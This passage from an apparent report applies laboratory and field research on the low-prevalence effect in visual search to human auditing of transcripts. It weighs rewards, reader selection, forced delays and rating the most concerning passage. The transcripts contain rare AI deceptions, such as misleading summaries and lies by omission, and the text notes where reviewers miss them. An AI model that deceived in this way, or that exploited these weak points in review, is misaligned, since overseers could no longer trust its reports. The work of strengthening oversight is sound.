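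If people neglect rare targets because looking for them rarely brings a reward, a larger reward might help. Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested this online with 36 people in each experiment. Participants searched for three household objects, such as a kettle or a helmet, among eight items. Half of the displays contained one of the three objects. The most common object appeared in 70% of those displays, the next in 20% and the rarest in 10%, so the rarest appeared in one of every 20 displays overall.

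In one experiment, participants earned seven points for finding the rarest object, two for the next rarest and one for the most common. In another, every object earned two points. The points were tickets in a £25 lottery, and participants earned them only by answering correctly within a second.

Participants missed the rarest object most often in both experiments. The published coefficients imply that the odds of missing it were about 7 times those for the most common object with equal rewards, and about 4 times with unequal rewards. In the unequal case, the rarest and most common objects were worth the same on average (10% of 7 points and 70% of 1 point). People who weighed only expected earnings should therefore have treated the two alike, but prevalence influenced participants more than reward did.

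The comparison between the two experiments was exploratory. Each experiment had different participants, and the time limit forced them to hurry. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also cite one earlier study in which rewards restored the detection of rare targets and two with contradictory findings. None of these results shows what higher pay would do for professionals who search carefully.

Paying for finds does cost the employer less than paying for accuracy. In the earlier example with one error in 100 items, the bonus for each correct result had to be at least $125, and the employer paid it on nearly every item. A bonus of $125 for each confirmed case gives a reviewer the same incentive to read carefully. But if one transcript in 100 is bad and careful reading catches 80% of those, the employer pays the bonus on only 0.8% of all transcripts, which averages $1 per transcript reviewed.

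Such a bonus also rewards reviewers for flagging doubtful conversations and arguing that they count. The auditor would need someone with no stake in the outcome to confirm the finds, and probably a small penalty for false alarms. Reviewers who received clean batches would earn no bonus, however carefully they read. Seeds would reduce this unfairness by giving everyone something to find.

### Choosing the readers

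Another option is to hire people who are good at finding rare targets. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the most useful of the five predictors was how well the students did on the same letter search when half of the displays contained a target. That score correlated at 0.67 with accuracy when 10% of displays contained a target, so it alone could account for about 45% of the variation in accuracy.

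An auditor could therefore learn a lot from a short test with many targets. On a score of hits minus false alarms, the students averaged 56% with common targets and 40% with rare ones. If scores follow a normal curve, the quarter of students who did best on the common targets would average about 58% on the rare ones. Selecting the best scorers could thus roughly offset the effect of rarity in this task, although they would still miss many targets.

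The two searches used the same kind of display in the same session, which probably strengthened the correlation. Nobody in the study hired people based on the test and then measured their later work. A test for transcript reviewers should use transcripts with known answers, because skill at finding a letter T may have little to do with noticing a misleading summary. The score would help rank candidates but would overstate the share of rare cases they would find on the job.

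Screeners also differed widely in the four-month field study at the airport. Differences between individuals explained more than five times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, pace, time of day and day of the study combined. Buser and colleagues suggest that paying attention to these differences might help more than controlling screeners' pace.

### Forced delays, gaze feedback and split displays

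Several attempts to make people search more thoroughly have failed. Forcing observers to wait before answering removed the low-prevalence effect for a target that was obvious at a glance, but not in harder searches. In other experiments that Becker and colleagues describe, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. They didn't search more thoroughly, and the effect was just as large.

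Kunar, Rich and Wolfe showed observers half of the items first and added the rest a second later, hoping that smaller sets would be easier to search completely. This did not help observers find rare targets, whether the two halves occupied separate areas or the same one. Filming people while they searched improved detection overall but didn't reduce the gap between rare and common targets.

Similar tools for transcripts would include a minimum reading time, a display of unread passages, and software that shows one part of a session at a time. The image results give little reason to expect much from them. The tools might still keep a reviewer from skipping a file altogether, which is a bigger risk in a long session than in a display of 12 letters. But they can't make a reviewer recognize that an innocent-looking sentence is false, and splitting a session could separate a claim from the evidence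 against it.

Telling people that targets are common probably won't do much either. The screeners in the 2020 baggage experiment knew how common threats would be, yet those who faced rare threats were still stricter in the second 20 minutes than in the first. They apparently had to experience the rarity before fully adjusting to it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* likewise notes that expectations formed from experience affect search differently from those given as instructions.

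Explaining why the work matters may help more. In Kunar and colleagues' mammogram search, a passage on the task's medical importance reduced misses. It made people readier to report a cancer, with no significant change in d′. Such a passage takes little effort to write, but professional reviewers may already know why their work matters.

### Asking for the most suspicious item

One change of instructions almost eliminated the low-prevalence effect. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was there. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people who searched in the usual way showed strong low-prevalence effects, but the researchers could not detect the effect in any of the three with the new instructions. According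 to Becker and colleagues, people frequently picked the actual target when there was one.

Because people cannot answer "absent" in this task, they have no criterion to make stricter and less reason to stop early. But they also have to pick an item from every display, including those with no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked was a target. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect returned in this yes-or-no decision.

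An auditor could adapt the first step by asking a reviewer to mark the most concerning passage in every transcript and rate it from 0 to 100, without giving a verdict. A second reviewer would then judge the highest-rated passages. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts are bad, and nine of them are among the 100 with the highest ratings. The second reviewer would face a prevalence of 9% instead of 1%. If rarity lowered all of the first reviewer's ratings but didn't change their order, the second reviewer would still get the same 100 passages.

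This adaptation is untested. The evidence for it comes from simple images, where a person can compare all the items in seconds. Finding the most concerning passage in a long session requires reading all of it, and a tired reviewer might pick the first passage that looks odd. A lie by omission may leave no suspicious passage to pick, so reviewers would also need a way to mark something as missing. Ratings could drift over several weeks, which is a reason to rank transcripts within small batches.

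The gain might also come mainly from how the auditor uses the ratings. In Epping and colleagues' study of blood cells, asking for probabilities reduced misses only when the team combined several people's answers.

| Measure | Evidence | Effect on misses | Cost | Closeness to transcript review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks and short shifts | Professionals, with targets in about 1% to 50% of images | Little or none, except possibly at a fast pace | Lost time and interrupted reading | Real work with rare targets, but short items |
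| Second independent reader | Mixed laboratory results; routine in English breast screening | Fewer misses, mainly of blatant cases | Twice the reading, plus settling disagreements | Moderate; the method carries over directly |
| One kind of target per reader | Laboratory searches for rare targets | Fewer misses | One reading for each kind | Low to moderate |
| Higher rewards for rare targets | Online volunteers; earlier studies conflict | Smaller gap between rare and common targets | Bonuses and checks on false alarms | Low |
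| Selecting readers by test | Students searching for letters at 10% prevalence | Probably fewer misses; nobody tested actual hiring | A test set with known answers | Low, unless the test uses transcripts |
| Stressing the work's importance | Untrained people, mammograms at 4% prevalence | Fewer misses in one small experiment | Almost none | Low |
| Forced delays, gaze feedback, split displays | Laboratory searches for rare targets | Little or none in harder searches | Slower work or special equipment | Low |
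| Picking the most target-like item | Laboratory volunteers | Effect not detected, but it returned with a yes-or-no decision | A pick from every item | Low |
| Marking and rating the most concerning passage | Untested | Unknown | A full reading, plus a second person's review | Designed for transcripts |
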